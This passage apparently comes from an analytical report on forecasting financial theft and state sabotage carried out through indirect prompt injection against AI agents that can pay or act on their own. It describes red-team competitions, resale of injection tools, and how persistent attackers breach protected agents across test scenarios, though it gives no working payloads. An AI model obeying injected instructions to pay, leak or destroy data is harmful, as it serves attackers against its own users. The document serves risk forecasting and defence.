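The calculation shows what would make theft pay, but a forecaster also needs a starting probability from history. The 13 threats in section 7 give a rough one. Indirect prompt injection has been public for about four years, so the relevant threats are the ten that had not yet done serious harm four years after their first demonstration. After that four-year mark, the ten went a combined 128 years without serious harm, counting up to 2026 for the two that had still done none. The other eight did become serious, which gives a rate of 8/128, or about 6 per cent a year. Over two years, the probability is 1 − (1 − 8/128)², or about 12 per cent.

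The 12 per cent figure is only a starting point. It is too high in that Section 7's list includes too many famous disasters. But two facts raise the estimate: $1 million is a lower threshold than most of those disasters passed, and agents are spreading faster than earlier technologies did.

A second estimate starts from conditions today. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that, by 2028, enough weakly protected agents can make payments unsupervised for theft from them to be clearly profitable. Suppose also that the chance of a confirmed $1 million theft is 50 per cent if that happens and 10 per cent if it doesn't. The overall chance of such a theft is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 30 per cent. These inputs are judgements, and someone who expects companies to keep a human in charge of payments would lower the first one.

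The two estimates, 12 and 30 per cent, average 21 per cent. Both are too rough for either to deserve much more weight, so about 20 per cent is a fair forecast for the question at the start of this section. Anyone who disagrees can say which input they would change.

### What another thousand pranks should do to it

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change when new evidence arrives:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the theft is coming ÷ chance of the evidence if it isn't)

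Suppose the forecast gives a 20 per cent chance of a $1 million theft, which is odds of 0.25, and next year's web scan finds 1,000 more pranks. People plant jokes whether or not a theft is coming, so the chance of finding that many might be 92 per cent if one is coming and 90 per cent if it isn't. Dividing 92 by 90 gives about 1.02, and multiplying the old odds by that gives about 0.256, so the forecast rises from 20 per cent to 20.4.

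Treating every prank in the same scan as separate evidence would inflate the forecast, because most pranks are copies. If each one were 0.2 per cent likelier when the theft is coming, a thousand separate pranks would multiply the odds by 1.002^1000, or about 7.4, and raise the forecast to 65 per cent. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* sorted its 15,387 injections into 363 templates, about 42 injections per template. At that rate, a thousand pranks would represent only 24 templates, and multiplying the odds by 1.002^24 would raise the forecast to less than 21 per cent.

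Copies cause the same problem in security testing. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, describes an experiment in which two automated tools attacked one small model. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. Researchers retrained a separate version of the model on each collection, then tried new attacks on 40 tasks where the model was known to be weak. In the worst case, attacks succeeded on 19 of the tasks against the version trained on the larger collection and on 11 against the other. The researchers think the tools had mostly reworded a few tricks, so the larger collection added copies but little variety.

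A single confirmed theft would be far more informative. Suppose a court document shows that someone stole $100,000 through injected instructions in 2027. If such a case is 60 per cent likely when a $1 million theft will follow and 10 per cent likely otherwise, the odds of the larger theft rise sixfold and the forecast rises from 20 to 60 per cent.

The forecast should also fall if 2027 passes without a reported $1 million theft. If such a theft is equally likely to happen in either year and would become public at once, a year without one halves the odds and lowers the forecast to 11 per cent. In practice the fall should be smaller, because a theft in 2027 might not be disclosed until later.

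### Indicators, from most to least useful

This table ranks five indicators and gives an example finding for each. The multipliers are judgements, and each new forecast starts from 20 per cent.

| Indicator | Where to look | Example of a finding | Multiply the odds by | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed losses | Court documents, police statements, victims' own reports | One theft of $100,000 | 6 | 60% |
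| Resale of working tools | Forum monitoring by Proofpoint and Bitsight | Several sellers with repeat customers | 2.5 | 38% |
| Agents' permissions | Default settings of major agents, payment companies' data, consumer surveys | A popular agent starts paying without approval by default | 2 | 33% |
| Compliance under adaptive attack | Gray Swan's competitions, companies' system cards | Success against protected agents doubles | 1.5 | 27% |
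| Nuisance share | Repeated scans of Common Crawl | 1,000 more pranks | 1.02 | 20% |

Confirmed losses rank first because they show that every term in the calculation was high enough at the same time. But a loss can be confirmed only after it happens, so a forecaster who tracked only losses would have no warning of the first theft.

Resale is the best early sign, because customers who renew a $150 subscription to one of the tools Proofpoint found have probably made more than $150 with it. Reviews, refund disputes and rising prices would be better evidence of whether the tools make money than the number of forum posts.

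Permissions rank above compliance because they are easier to interpret. When a company lets its agent pay without approval, it announces the change, and the change helps every thief. But a single model's compliance rate can range from 0.1 to 57 per cent, depending on the attacker.

Tests of compliance need attackers who adapt, because models soon learn to resist a fixed list of tricks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that the company trained its own automated attacker after its latest models had saturated the usual tests. Gray Swan's competition is the most useful regular source. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that it has run repeatedly since late 2025, most recently in August 2026, and also describes a three-week bounty for attacks on agents as customers use them. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* covers long office tasks and reports successful attacks on models from every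 leading provider. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so its rates need to be compared with another source's.

The multipliers in the table shouldn't all be multiplied together. If a popular agent starts making payments without approval and tool sales then rise, the second event is partly a result of the first, so multiplying by 2 and then by 2.5 would count some of the same evidence twice.

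### States and people who want destruction

The 20 per cent forecast covers only theft. States and people who want to destroy something don't need to make a profit, so their attacks need a separate forecasting question. One possible question is whether, by the end of 2028, a government will publicly blame a state for injecting instructions that made an AI agent leak secrets, destroy data or disrupt an essential service.

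Which test result matters depends on the attacker. A thief with a web page depends on the average success rate across thousands of agents, but an intelligence agency may need only one success against one agent, and it can keep trying. In Gray Swan's hardest coding test, Fable 5.1 with its extra safeguard resisted 87 per cent of attempts, but the attacker got through at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. That resistance rate would put off many thieves, but a ministry should worry about how many scenarios were eventually breached. Real targets can notice repeated failed attacks and respond, which the test didn't allow for.

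The best indicators of an attack by a state are a conflict that gives the state a reason to act and AI agents with access to something it wants. A forecaster should raise the estimate when a war begins, as the 2026 attacks on American water systems suggest, or when utilities and ministries give agents control of important systems, even if nobody has made money from injection. There are too few past cases to calculate a meaningful yearly rate, so a wide range, perhaps 5 to 20 per cent, is better than a single number.

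For people who want destruction for its own sake, the indicators to watch are how often models comply with their requests and how many agents can delete files without asking for permission.

### Errors that show in the finished forecast

Several common mistakes are easy to spot once a forecast is on paper.

- If the forecast has no date or deciding source, its author probably hasn't settled what would count as being wrong. Words like "increasingly" and "soon" often stand where the date should be.
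- A sentence such as "only 1 per cent of attacks are serious, so the risk is low" treats a share of visible attempts as a probability of harm. It ignores hidden attacks and the size of the losses.
- A probability that leaps after each new web scan suggests that the author is counting copies as independent evidence.
- Some forecasts about hijacked agents rely on cases of spies and extortionists using AI, which is a separate kind of abuse.
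- An author who quotes one success rate without the model, the number of attempts or the safeguards has probably picked whichever test suited the argument.
- When the same "20 per cent within two years" appears every December, the author has not updated for the years in which nothing happened.
- A forecast that dismisses sabotage because there is no money in it has applied the thief's calculation to people who aren't thieves.
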